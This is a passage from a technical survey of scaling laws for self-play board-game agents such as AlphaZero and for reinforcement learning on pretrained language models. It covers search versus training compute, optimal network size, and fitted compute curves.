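In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton, who led the study of single-agent scaling laws, applies the same model to how often language-model agents complete tasks of different lengths. The task gets a number of random draws proportional to how long it takes people, the agent gets a number set by its ability, and the agent succeeds if it has the highest draw. This predicts that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, which corresponds to a slope of 1 on logarithmic axes. The fitted slopes for 14 AI models were between 0.71 and 1.13. Toby Ord replied that it would be more natural to model an agent as facing the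 parts of a task one after another. Since the same formula roughly fits such different contests, its fit to Hex is weak evidence that Hex agents work by sampling strategies.

### Trading training for search

AlphaZero can use a different amount of search in play than in training. Jones found that an agent trained with ten times the compute could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search. Conversely, ten times the search replaces about seven times the training compute, a gain of roughly 420 Elo on the rising part of the curve.

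Which of the two is cheaper depends on how much the agent will play, because a developer pays for training once and for search at every move. Let T be the training compute, S the search compute per move and M the number of moves the agent will ever make. At a fixed strength, S is proportional to T^(−1.18), since 10^1.18 is about 15. The total, T + M·S, is then lowest when

T = 1.18·M·S.

Training should therefore take slightly more compute than all the agent's moves combined. An agent that will play millions of games should train longer and search less per move than one built for a single match. This trade-off has limits, because an agent has to evaluate at least one position per move and, as Fogelson and colleagues point out, the ratings in Jones's study eventually level off as search increases.

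*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess network of 6.3 million parameters, trained for 2.5 days on eight graphics cards. Its Elo rating rose from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. If playing without search counts as one search, this is an average gain of about 320 Elo for each tenfold increase in searches.

Language models allow similar trades. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* describes five techniques for trading between training and inference compute, including tree search and having a model write out its reasoning. Ord's Forethought essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates that ten times the inference compute often improves a language model as much as 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute. The factor of 7 for Hex falls within this range but does not independently confirm it, because Ord bases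 the range on the Hex study and the Epoch AI report.

### Network size and compute in Connect Four and Pentago

While Jones varied the size of the game, Neumann and Gros studied how network size affects strength in two fixed games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a seven-column grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they place marbles on a 6×6 board, rotate a quarter of the board 90 degrees after each placement, and try to line up five. A Connect Four player has at most 7 possible moves per turn and a Pentago player up to 288, but Pentago games are shorter, averaging 17 turns compared with 25.

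Neumann and Gros used networks of fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. They kept the number of layers constant and varied their width from 4 to 256 units. Every agent trained for 10,000 updates and used up to 300 search steps per move, both in training and in the rated games. They repeated each training run with six random seeds and rated 1,326 agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago. They mostly used the default settings of an existing program, without tuning them.

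"Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model" reports two power laws for playing strength γ. Among agents trained until further training hardly helped, strength grew with the number of parameters N as N^0.88 in Connect Four and N^0.87 in Pentago. Among the strongest agents at each compute budget C, it grew as C^0.55 in both games. Averaging over the six seeds instead of picking the best agents barely changed the compute exponents, so the compute law does not depend on lucky runs.

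The two laws together give the best network size for each budget:

1. A fully trained network of size N has a strength proportional to N^0.88.
2. The best agent for a budget C has a strength proportional to C^0.55. Its network has the optimal size, N_opt, but is not fully trained.
3. Suppose that this agent always reaches the same fraction of the strength its network would have after full training. Its strength is then also proportional to N_opt^0.88.
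4. Equating the two expressions gives N_opt^0.88 ∝ C^0.55, and so N_opt ∝ C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.63.

Neumann and Gros do not state the assumption in step 3, but the derivation needs it. Hilton and colleagues' formula for single agents has the same property. The data also support the result. When Neumann and Gros plotted the best agents' network sizes against compute, a line with the predicted slope fitted well in both games after they adjusted only its height.

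With a hundred times the compute, the best network is about 18 times as big and trains on about 5.5 times as many positions. Unlike the exponents for strength, the exponent for network size can be compared directly with language modelling, where careful measurement gave 0.50 and the older method 0.73. Neumann and Gros expect that tuning could shift their exponents, as it did for language models, and consider the existence of the power laws more important than the exponents' values.

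The next table converts the exponents into an agent's expected score against an otherwise similar opponent.

| Resource | Exponent | Elo per tenfold increase | Score with twice as much | Score with ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, Hex | 1.25 | 500 | 70% | 95% |
| Compute, toy model | 1 | 400 | 67% | 91% |
| Parameters, Connect Four | 0.88 | 352 | 65% | 88% |
| Compute, Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% | 78% |

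The score for parameters applies only if both agents are fully trained, and the larger network needs more compute to train fully. The survey by Sengupta and colleagues quotes 0.88 and 0.55 side by side without this condition, so readers could overestimate the benefit of spending a fixed compute budget on a larger network.

Giving every agent 300 search steps also favours large networks, because each of their steps takes more arithmetic. To test this, Neumann and Gros had fully trained Connect Four agents play with equal compute per move, which let the smallest networks search up to a hundred times as many steps as the largest. Strength still grew with size among the smaller networks, but the largest fell below the trend, and the drop began at smaller sizes when compute per move was low. At the highest levels of compute, a power law held for all but the largest networks, with an exponent well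 below 0.88. An agent that has to move quickly may therefore play better with a network smaller than the optimal size given by the scaling law for training.

### Is the growth in strength sublinear?

In Connect Four and Pentago, strength grows sublinearly with both parameters and compute, with exponents below 1. Doubling an agent's strength takes about 3.5 times the compute in those games, but only about 1.7 times in Hex, where the compute exponent is 1.25, or roughly 1.3 by Neumann and Gros's estimate. Sublinear growth is therefore specific to particular games and training setups rather than a general property of multi-agent learning.

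Nobody knows why Hex differs. Neumann and Gros suggest that the type of game may matter, or the shape of the network, because Jones made networks deeper as well as wider. Training both kinds of network on the same game would help separate these explanations, but neither study did so. Draws may also matter, because they pull average scores towards one half and can occur in Connect Four and Pentago but not in Hex.

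The close agreement between Connect Four and Pentago led Neumann and Gros to suggest that games might fall into classes with shared exponents. Two games are little evidence for this, and the third game they tested, a seed-capturing board game called Oware, did not match. Its exponents were 0.75 for parameters and 0.37 for compute. These values are less reliable, because the agents had not finished training and the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones.

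Other studies have found exponents close to 0.55. The single-agent ratings of Zheng and colleagues correspond to 0.60 in StarPilot and 0.56 in Craftax. Neumann and Gros estimate an exponent of roughly 0.5 for strength against experience, using published ratings of simulated humanoid footballers. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the footballers' exponent relates strength to data rather than compute, and the StarPilot and Craftax agents never played each other.

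Whether the exponent is above or below 1 depends partly on whether we count single games or matches. In Connect Four, an agent with twice its opponent's compute should win about 59% of games if none are drawn. It would win about 70% of best-of-seven matches, which is the share of single games that a Hex agent wins with the same advantage. Counting matches would therefore make the growth look faster than linear, although the agents were the same. Sublinear growth in Connect Four still raises Elo steadily, by 220 points for each tenfold increase in compute, until the agents approach perfect play.

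Language-model loss behaves differently, so comparing its exponent of 0.076 with 0.55 does not show which kind of learning scales better. Suppose one developer always has ten times as much compute as another. As both budgets grow, the difference between their language models' losses shrinks towards zero. In a game that follows the Connect Four law, the agent trained with more compute keeps scoring 78% against the other, as long as both are well below perfect play. Fogelson and colleagues prove that a difference like the one in loss must eventually close for any performance measure that has an upper limit and never falls as compute grows.

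### Larger networks and early stopping

Larger networks outperformed smaller ones trained on the same number of positions, much as Kaplan and colleagues had found for language models. The comparison is harder to interpret in self-play, however, because a larger network that becomes stronger also gets a stronger opponent and better games to learn from. Its advantage may therefore come partly from the data.

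Neumann and Gros found that larger networks need more positions to reach the compute-efficient frontier, even though they are more sample-efficient. According to their exponents, a network twice as big should train on about 1.5 times as many positions, compared with twice as many tokens under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for language models.

As with single agents, making the best use of compute means stopping training well before an agent has finished improving. In Connect Four, agents kept getting considerably stronger after that point. If the rule applies to AlphaZero's published versions at all, their networks were too small for the compute used to train them.

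### Why network loss was a poor guide

In language modelling, a lower test loss usually goes with better performance on other tasks. The Connect Four networks had seemed to lack such a link, because their errors on positions from random games were only weakly related to how well they played. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, tested this again on positions from the agents' own training games, still using a perfect solver to find the true results. Larger networks predicted these results clearly better than smaller ones, so the apparent lack of a link was probably due in large part to the random positions.

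They also found that the positions follow Zipf's law, as words in a language do. If positions are ranked from most to least common, their frequency falls roughly as a power of their rank, with exponents between 0.75 and 1.05. This happens because games branch. Every game starts from the same position, but few reach any particular position twenty moves later. The networks were most accurate on the most common positions, even though these come early in the game and take a conventional solver far longer to work out than later ones.

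One theory of language models derives their scaling laws from a similar pattern. It assumes that a model learns separate skills in order of frequency and that each skill takes up a fixed share of its parameters. As Neumann and Gros present it, the exponent for loss against model size is then the Zipf exponent minus one. For these board games, that exponent would be between −0.25 and 0.05, so the loss would stay nearly constant or rise with size. The theory therefore cannot apply to these games unchanged, but position frequencies and scaling do seem to be connected. When Neumann and Gros made the agents' choice of moves less random in rated games, the frequencies of positions and the size exponent for playing strength changed together. They conclude that no theory yet explains how the frequencies of positions lead to the scaling of Elo.

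### Where the trend ends

Playing strength levels off near perfect play in Pentago, as it does in Connect Four. To check this, Neumann and Gros built a near-perfect Pentago opponent by giving their best agent ten times the usual search and restricting its first 17 moves to optimal ones from a four-terabyte database. The ratings of the largest Pentago agents flattened close to this opponent's level.

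In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for language models, the loss approaches its minimum E gradually, and researchers have to estimate E from the same curve they are fitting. In the two board games, by contrast, Elo followed the straight line almost until agents played perfectly, so researchers could hardly tell from the fit that progress was about to stop.

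## Why the laws may not carry over to chess and Go

The idea that these laws break down in chess and Go began as a caution from Neumann and Gros, who had not measured such a failure. They fitted the best network size against training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, then extended the line to two DeepMind programs, AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go, and its successor AlphaZero. Both programs had networks much smaller than the best size on that line for their compute. If the law applied to them, networks up to 100 times as big would have played better after the same amount of training. They added that the law might not apply, because the games and the networks differ so much, and left the question to later work.

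The law may fail in larger games, or DeepMind may have made its networks too small. Small networks may also have been the right choice, because a program has to pick its moves quickly. These explanations all assume that the comparison is reliable, which is worth checking first.

### A long extrapolation

The largest networks in the small-game experiments had about 230,000 parameters for Connect Four and 300,000 for Pentago, counting the connections between layers. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues report in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) that AlphaZero's network had 27.6 million, and a network 100 times that size would have nearly 3 billion. At the fitted exponent of 0.63, going from 300,000 parameters to 3 billion takes about two million times the compute. Zheng and colleagues extrapolated over a factor of 100 at most when they tested their laws for single agents.

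Small errors in the exponent grow over such a long extrapolation. Oware, the third game that Neumann and Gros tried, gave an exponent of 0.49. Starting from the same 300,000 parameters, it gives about 400 million instead of 3 billion, and an exponent of 0.31 would give AlphaZero's actual size. Neumann and Gros also drew the Oware line and found that both DeepMind networks were still too small, but by much less.

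The law could also have the right exponent but the wrong coefficient. A network that is 100 times too small for its budget would be the right size for a budget about 1,500 times smaller. So if chess takes 1,500 times as much compute as Connect Four at every network size, AlphaZero's network was the right size. Coefficients do differ this much between tasks. The gap between Dota 2 and the MNIST task was about 2,000-fold, and perfect play in Hex takes 118,000 times as much compute on a 9×9 board as on a 3×3 one. However, the best network sizes for Connect Four and Pentago fall on a single line, even though the games are quite different.

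Neumann and Gros take the long tails in both programs' published training curves, where strength hardly improves, as a sign that the DeepMind networks were too small. Training that makes the best use of compute stops well before that point. But a curve can also flatten because the training method has reached its limit, so the tails don't show that a larger network would have helped.

Taken literally, the law would have drastically changed AlphaZero's training, which used 44 million games according to Ruoss and colleagues. If evaluating each position took 100 times as much compute, the same total compute would cover only 440,000 games, and a network with billions of parameters would have to learn chess from them. That may be possible. When Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on annotated human games, those with 7 million parameters or more overfitted on 10,000 games but not on 100,000. However,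 their largest network had only 270 million parameters, and it did not have to generate its own training data.

### Parameters or operations?

Neumann and Gros used fully connected networks, in which each parameter takes part in one multiplication per position. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used convolutional residual networks, which apply the same parameters at every point of the board. Each parameter therefore takes part in about 64 multiplications per position in chess and 361 in Go, so a residual network needs about that many times as much compute as a fully connected network with the same number of parameters.

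The extrapolation compares the two types of network by parameter count. Neumann and Gros name the change of network as a reason for doubt, and its effect could be large. Hilton and colleagues had a similar problem with their Procgen networks and recommended measuring size in operations instead. By that measure, the line for the small games doesn't move, but the size of a chess network rises by a factor of 64 and that of a Go network by 361. A hundredfold shortfall would then shrink to a factor of 1.6 in chess, while in Go the network would be 3.6 times too big.

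This correction is rough, and nobody has shown that a law stated in operations holds across such different networks. But most of the gap may come from the choice of unit, so the gap is weak evidence that the DeepMind networks were too small.

The agents in the small games also searched less, using up to 300 steps per move, compared with 800 for AlphaZero and, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), 1,600 for AlphaGo Zero. With the same compute, an agent that searches more per move learns from fewer positions. If the extra steps added nothing to what the network learned from each position, they would lower the best network size by a factor of two to three.

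A network's shape also affects its performance. Ruoss and colleagues compared chess networks that had the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. With 4 layers they solved 41% of chess puzzles, and with 16 layers they solved 81%. A law for chess that counts only parameters would miss this difference.

### Branching, board size and draws

People often attribute the difficulty of Go to its branching factor, the number of legal moves a player can choose from. The table compares the four games. The number of turns in chess comes from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, by Bertil Braun. The number for Go is calculated from figures in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) for Wu's program KataGo, which stored about a quarter of all turns, or 241 million positions from 4.2 million games, some of them on smaller boards.

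| Game | Legal moves per turn | Average turns per game | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | up to 7 | 25 | possible |
| Pentago | up to 288 | 17 | possible |
| Chess | about 30 | 104 | common between strong programs |
| Go | about 250 | about 230 | impossible with the usual 7.5 bonus points for the second player |

Branching alone is unlikely to make the law fail, because chess and Go both lie between Connect Four and Pentago, which have nearly the same exponents. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) notes that one move by each player can lead to 400 positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. In Pentago, one move by each player allows about 80,000 sequences.

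Chess and Go stand out more for the length of their games and the number of possible positions. Go has around 10^170 legal positions, whereas a Connect Four board has at most 3^42 arrangements, or about 10^20. In Hex, a larger board changed only the coefficient, and perfect play took about 7 times the compute for each added row. If that pattern continued to 19×19, the size of a Go board, perfect play at Hex would take 7^10, or about 280 million, times as much compute as on a 9×9 board. Nobody has tested the pattern that far, and it may not apply to Go, which is a different game.

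A longer game also gives the learner less information per move. Wu points out that AlphaZero gets only one noisy result from each game to train its estimates of who will win. If this has the same effect as the longer horizon in the MNIST task, it should also mostly affect the coefficient.

Draws can flatten the curve of Elo against compute in chess. Braun's final model drew 56 of 100 games against its hardest opponent. Suppose two very strong programs draw 90% of their games and the better one wins all the rest. It scores 55%, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 Elo points, however much more compute it used. Fogelson and colleagues observe that playing strength can grow without limit in a game without draws, but may not if draws are possible. Strength in chess may therefore level off while programs are still some way from perfect play.

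Draws should have less effect on the best network size, which depends only on which network is strongest at each compute budget. Draws shrink the differences between networks without changing their order, so a researcher would need more games to find the best size but should find the same one.

### Were small networks the right choice for quick moves?

Programs have limited time in a match, and a smaller network can search more positions in that time. Neumann and Gros offer this as a reason to prefer small networks. In their tests with equal compute per move, the largest Connect Four networks fell below the trend. DeepMind's networks could therefore have been too small to get the best result from a given amount of training, but still the right size for a timed match.

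Braun's experiments provide a partial test in chess. He trained small networks to copy what larger ones had learned, then played them against each other. One small network had 474,000 parameters, about a thirteenth as many as the larger one. When both made 64 searches per move, the small network was 291 Elo points weaker. Given equal time, it could make about 186 searches to the larger network's 64, but it was still 166 points weaker. It matched the larger one only with 850 searches. Both networks then did the same amount of arithmetic, but the small one would have taken more than four times as long.

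Braun concludes that deeper search increased the better network's advantage. In another pair, the smaller network trailed by 176 points when both made 25 searches and by 258 when both made 250. So at these sizes, a chess program with limited time should use the larger network. The result doesn't show what was best for AlphaZero, whose network was several times bigger than any of these. A copy may also play worse than a small network that learned from its own games.

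### When larger networks forget the opening

In their later paper on Zipf's law, Neumann and Gros investigated why larger networks sometimes play worse. They started from how often positions occur, and a simple game shows how branching makes these frequencies follow Zipf's law. If every position offers b moves and players choose at random, there are b^t possible positions after t moves, each occurring in one game in b^t. The number of positions that are at least as common is also roughly b^t, so the position with rank n occurs in about one game in n. Earlier studies had found the same kind of law in the openings of human chess and Go games.

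Learning the most common positions first works well in Connect Four and Pentago, where they come early in the game and matter most. Neumann and Gros found that it goes wrong in Oware and Checkers, where strength first rises with network size and then falls, a case of inverse scaling like the one in Craftax. They trace the fall to how the games end:

1. In both games, players remove pieces until few or none are left. The number of possible positions grows at first and then shrinks again. With only two kings left on a Checkers board, for example, there are just 992 arrangements.
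2. The same endings therefore come up again and again, and rank among the most common positions. In Oware, the hundred or so most common positions are all openings, but soon after that, endings make up more than 80%.
3. Small networks have room for little besides the openings. Larger ones also learn the endings, which are easy, since a search can work out the few moves that remain.
4. As the larger networks get better at endings, they get worse at openings. During the training of the largest Oware network, its predictions for early positions improved at first and then deteriorated, while those for late positions kept improving.
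5. A good opening matters far more than an ending that search could solve anyway, so the agent becomes weaker.

A larger network should have room for both, so its forgetting needs a further explanation. Neumann and Gros suggest that the correct predictions for early positions change during training. Two random players usually draw from an opening position in Oware, but with perfect play the first player wins, so the result the network should predict shifts as the agents improve. The correct predictions for endings hardly change. Earlier research had shown that changing targets can leave parts of a network permanently inactive. Large networks may therefore lose accuracy on openings but keep it on endings.

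The evidence for this account is incomplete. Removing all late positions from the training data did not fix the problem in Oware. The analysis by frequency also leaves out positions that occurred only once, which were most of the positions the agents encountered. In Checkers, endings mix with other positions more gradually, so their influence is harder to see. In their first paper, Neumann and Gros had suspected a different cause in Oware: the network receives positions as whole numbers rather than zeros and ones. They had seen large networks fail in a toy game with similar input, and fixed the failure by replacing the old network only after the new one had proved stronger, a safeguard AlphaGo Zero had already used.

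None of this predicts a failure in chess or Go. Neumann and Gros say that the two games lack the converging structure of Oware and Checkers. A game of Go usually ends with many stones on the board, in one of a vast number of arrangements. Chess players capture pieces, but checkmate can end the game while the board is still fairly full. If the proposed mechanism is right, chess and Go should behave more like Connect Four and Pentago in this respect.

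Chess endings are also far from trivial. An earlier version of Braun's system left the late parts of long games out of most of its training and searched them less deeply. The agents then often failed to win from winning positions, and around 30% of games reached the length limit. The system labelled these unfinished games with unreliable estimates of the result, which at one stage affected more than a third of the training data. After Braun restored the endings with full search and made several other changes, the agents learned to finish their games again. Using some of a chess network's capacity on endings is therefore not necessarily wasteful.

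The frequency of positions does seem to matter in chess. According to Neumann and Gros, Ruoss and colleagues found that networks solved more puzzles when they were trained on all positions equally often than when they were trained on positions as often as these occur in human games.

### Evidence from chess and Go

No one appears to have published a fit of the best network size against training compute for chess or Go. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues cited only the studies of Hex, Connect Four and Pentago as work on how AlphaZero scales. The evidence from chess and Go comes from research with other aims.

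*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* covers decades of chess and Go programs. In chess, Elo rose so regularly with computing power that other factors, such as better algorithms, account for only 12% of the variation. Fogelson and colleagues interpret this kind of trend as a power law in playing strength, as in the small games. But many of these programs had no neural network to train, so they used their computing power to search during play. Algorithms also improved over the same decades as hardware, so some of the gains attributed to computing power may have come from better algorithms.

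Wu's KataGo shows how much the training method can matter. It learned by self-play like AlphaZero, but with several improvements to the search, the network and the training targets. It overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the compute and a final network of the same size. A gain like this mostly changes the coefficient of a scaling law. But Wu also reports that three of his improvements made little difference early in training and more later. They made the curve of Elo against compute steeper, so an exponent measured with the original method might not hold for an improved one.

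KataGo also used larger networks as training went on. It started with 6 blocks of layers and moved to 10, 15 and then 20, with wider blocks each time. The first change came after 0.75 days and the last after 7.5 days, and across the three changes the compute needed to evaluate a position rose about 24-fold. Wu switched to each larger network once it predicted moves and results as well as the current one. His schedule fits the idea that the best size grows with compute, but he did not test whether another schedule would have worked better. KataGo's training has since grown from the equivalent of 513 days on a single graphics card to more than 15,000, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), and its latest networks are stronger than the original.

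In chess, the volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, have also moved to larger networks. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that their training run of April 2024 used a transformer with 100 million parameters and searched 600 positions per move. The transformer is nearly four times the size of AlphaZero's network, far less than a hundred times. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes Leela as the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. But its developers changed the network's design as well as its size, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from size.

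Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, report that a transformer with a better way of representing the relations between squares clearly outplayed AlphaZero's network while using an eighth of the computation. They conclude that such design improvements can largely replace scale. A network that seems too small may therefore be limited by its design instead.

In the cleanest comparison of model sizes, Ruoss and colleagues trained three transformers to copy the evaluations of the chess engine Stockfish. The transformers choose moves without search. The table also includes AlphaZero's network, which learned by self-play and played in the same tournament.

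| Network | Parameters | Elo without search | Elo with 400 search steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 9 million | 2,025 | – |
| Medium transformer | 136 million | 2,259 | – |
| Large transformer | 270 million | 2,299 | – |
| AlphaZero, choosing by estimated result | 27.6 million | 1,992 | 2,470 |

Over the whole range, the transformers gained about 185 Elo points for each tenfold increase in parameters, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.46 for playing strength. Fully trained Connect Four agents had an exponent of 0.88. The lower figure does not show that the law fails in chess, because the transformers copied a fixed teacher, used no search and all trained for the same number of steps. Connect Four agents that trained for less time also had lower exponents. The gain from 136 to 270 million parameters was only 40 points, but with an uncertainty of about 20 points, it is impossible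 to tell whether the gains were shrinking. The results do show that playing strength in chess can keep rising with network size up to 270 million parameters, at least with enough good data.

AlphaZero's results show that search adds a lot to a network's strength, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes a similarly large effect for AlphaGo Zero. Braun's model gained nearly 1,600 Elo points from 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase added only 137. A law for network size could look quite different depending on how much search the agents use when they play.

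Braun's study also contains the closest thing to a direct test of network size in self-play chess. Training began with a small network and moved to one with 6.3 million parameters a little over halfway through. A network about 1.6 times as large, by the usual count for convolutional networks, then replaced it, starting with exactly the same predictions. The larger network matched its predecessor's strength but did not surpass it in the training time available.

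This result is only weak evidence against the scaling law, because the expected gain was small. With the exponent from Connect Four, a fully trained network 1.6 times as big should gain about 75 Elo points. Braun's final ratings, each from a match of 100 games, were uncertain by around 50 points either way, and the larger network had little time to improve. Because it started as a copy, it may also have been tied to the smaller network's way of representing the game. Strength had nearly stopped rising before the change, and Braun lists larger networks, deeper search, fresher data and a larger store of past games as possible ways past the plateau. He recommends comparing them at equal compute, which was not possible in his own run.

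### An experiment that would decide the question

A researcher could apply Zheng and colleagues' equal-compute comparisons to chess almost unchanged, using about five compute budgets for the fit. Compute would have to include the search that produces the games, and agent size should be measured in operations per position. The researcher would then predict the best size for a budget ten times larger and test the prediction by training agents smaller and larger than that size.

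The result would separate the explanations for AlphaZero's small network:

- If the best size follows a power law that passes well above AlphaZero's network at AlphaZero's compute, the network was too small.
- If the power law passes close to AlphaZero's network, the size was about right, and only the coefficient or exponent from the small games fails to carry over.
- If the best size stops growing with compute, or the prediction for the larger budget fails badly, the law itself breaks down in chess.

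Running two tournaments with the same agents, one with equal numbers of searches and one with equal time per move, could show whether a smaller network's speed justifies using it. Time has to be measured because the amount of arithmetic a network does doesn't reliably predict its speed. In one of Braun's benchmarks, a network with 112 channels per layer did less arithmetic than one with 128 but evaluated fewer positions per second.

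The agents should play each other as well as outside opponents, because ratings against a single engine can mislead. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model whose rating against Stockfish was 1,890, compared with 2,001 and 2,021 for two rivals. Those ratings imply scores of about 35% and 32% against them, but it scored 57.5% and 56.1%. In Go, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes opponents trained specifically to exploit KataGo, which exposed a weakness that ordinary matches between similar agents would not reveal.

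Such an experiment no longer needs a large laboratory. Braun's final training run cost $43.20 in rented hardware. Training six network sizes three times each at five budgets, with that run as the largest and each budget about three times the one below, would cost roughly $1,100. Testing the prediction at ten times the compute, with four sizes and three repeats, would add about $5,200. Finding good training settings and playing the rating games would cost extra, and AlphaZero's own budget would still be far beyond the largest run. For even less, a researcher could train convolutional networks on Connect Four and check whether they fall on the same line as the fully connected ones when compute is measured in operations. If they did, much of the supposed hundredfold shortfall would disappear.

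## Reinforcement learning on pretrained language models

AlphaZero and nearly all the other agents discussed so far started from random parameters. Developers of language models instead apply reinforcement learning to a network already trained on a huge amount of text. Such a model often succeeds at a task on its first attempts, so it has successes to learn from straight away.

### First successes and automatic checkers

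In the simplest case, the task is a mathematics problem, the model's whole answer is the episode, and the only reward comes at the end, from a program that checks the result. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) removed the model's reasoning and checked the final answer with algebra software. For programming problems, they ran the code against tests. Checkers like these can grade millions of attempts, but they reward a lucky guess as much as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

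Many studies use a policy gradient method called GRPO, which needs no value function:

1. The model makes n attempts at the same problem, and each earns a reward of 0 or 1.
2. The learner subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation within the group.
3. It makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

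If all n attempts succeed or all fail, every result in step 2 is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing. When the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a 45% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 99% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. At a 1% chance, only 8% of such groups do, and 512 attempts per problem are needed to bring the share back to 99%. At one in a million, which is still higher than a random network would likely achieve, 512 attempts include a success and a failure on only about one problem in 2,000. An all-or-nothing reward is therefore practical mainly because pretraining has already raised the success rate.

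How best to train a model also depends on its starting success rate. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) sorted mathematics problems by how often a 7-billion-parameter model already solved them. It succeeded in 30% to 60% of attempts on the "easy" problems and in at most one attempt in 16 on the "hard" ones. On the easy problems, the model soon stopped exploring unless training included a bonus for varied output, but the same kind of bonus made training unstable on the hard ones.

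Much of the improvement comes from the model using its existing abilities more often. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 16% to 33%. But given 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems, the trained model solved 25 at least once, while the original had solved 27. On a puzzle task that the original rarely solved, the share solved within 1,024 attempts instead rose from 34% to 51%. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 answers by the original to the same question, so training may do more than make existing strategies more frequent.

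### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues describe the pass rate R on new problems after training compute C as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Rearranging the formula gives

(A − R) / (R − R₀) = (C_mid/C)^B.

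The left side is the remaining gain divided by the gain already made. If R₀ is zero and A is a perfect score, this is the fail-to-success ratio, which Hilton and colleagues found to follow a power law in CoinRun. The S-shaped curve is thus closely related to that law, but its ceiling may be well below a perfect score.

In runs of 16,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), B was about 2. At that value, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes four times the compute. Each doubling after that cuts the remaining gap to about a quarter of its size, but the gap is by then at most 20% of the possible gain.

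The whole study used over 400,000 GPU-hours. In the longest run, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the earliest 1,500. The resulting forecast closely matched the rest of the run. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours, and the forecast up to 45,000 was similarly accurate.

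These are real forecasts, but they extend the data by factors of only 2 and 2.8, and a curve that has begun to flatten is relatively easy to extend. The comparison with an ordinary power law is more persuasive. A power law with an adjustable ceiling, fitted to the same 50,000 GPU-hours, put the ceiling at 100%, or at 74% when the fit left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours. The S-shaped curve put it at 64.5% both times, and the actual pass rate levelled off near 65%.

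The ceiling depends on both the model and the recipe, meaning the full set of training choices. In one comparison, computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger batches and a higher limit on answer length also raised the ceiling, though they slowed early progress. A recipe that leads early can therefore fall behind in longer runs, and Khatri and colleagues warn in their conference slides that longer training cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling. However, when they undid the choices in their final recipe one at a time, most changes affected the speed of learning much more than the ceiling.

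### The log-linear law

The competing formula is a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

R = R₀ + b·ln(C/C_ref).

C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. Every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, 2.3·b. The law has no ceiling and eventually predicts scores above 100%, so it can hold only over a limited range.

The table compares an S-shaped curve (B = 1) with a straight line that touches it at the midpoint, to show why the two laws are hard to tell apart.

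| Compute, relative to the midpoint | Share of possible gain, S-shaped curve | Share of possible gain, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 80% | 85% |
| 10 | 91% | 108% |
| 100 | 99% | 165% |

Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested both formulas on two runs of the same 14-billion-parameter model, one with mathematics problems only and one with programming problems added. They fitted the formulas to the first 200 updates and ended the runs at 350, by which point training had used nearly twice the compute of the fitted range. Both formulas explained over 99% of the variation in the average score within that range. The forecasts were highly reliable for mathematics and the average score, but less so for coding and planning. The test doesn't show whether the forecasts fail at more than twice the fitted compute.

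Neither law predicted both runs better. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run curved away from it, and the S-shaped curve gave better predictions in mathematics and planning, where the straight line's predictions were increasingly too high. Cheng, Huang and colleagues derived both formulas as approximations to the same simplified model, in which training shifts probability among a fixed set of strategies. Both approximations hold only over a limited stretch of training, so a good fit is poor evidence for or against a ceiling on performance.

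A fitted performance ceiling can be uncertain when training stops early. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the ceiling for the mixed run was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours but 38.0% with compute measured in updates. For the mathematics run, the fitted ceiling was 100%, with a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours.

A model can exceed even a stable ceiling if it is trained differently. On the 2024 AIME, the fitted ceiling for the mathematics run was 36%. The same model reached 46% after 200 updates on the mixed problems, and it reached 63% after learning to imitate 40,000 solutions written by a larger model.

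### Model size and the number of attempts

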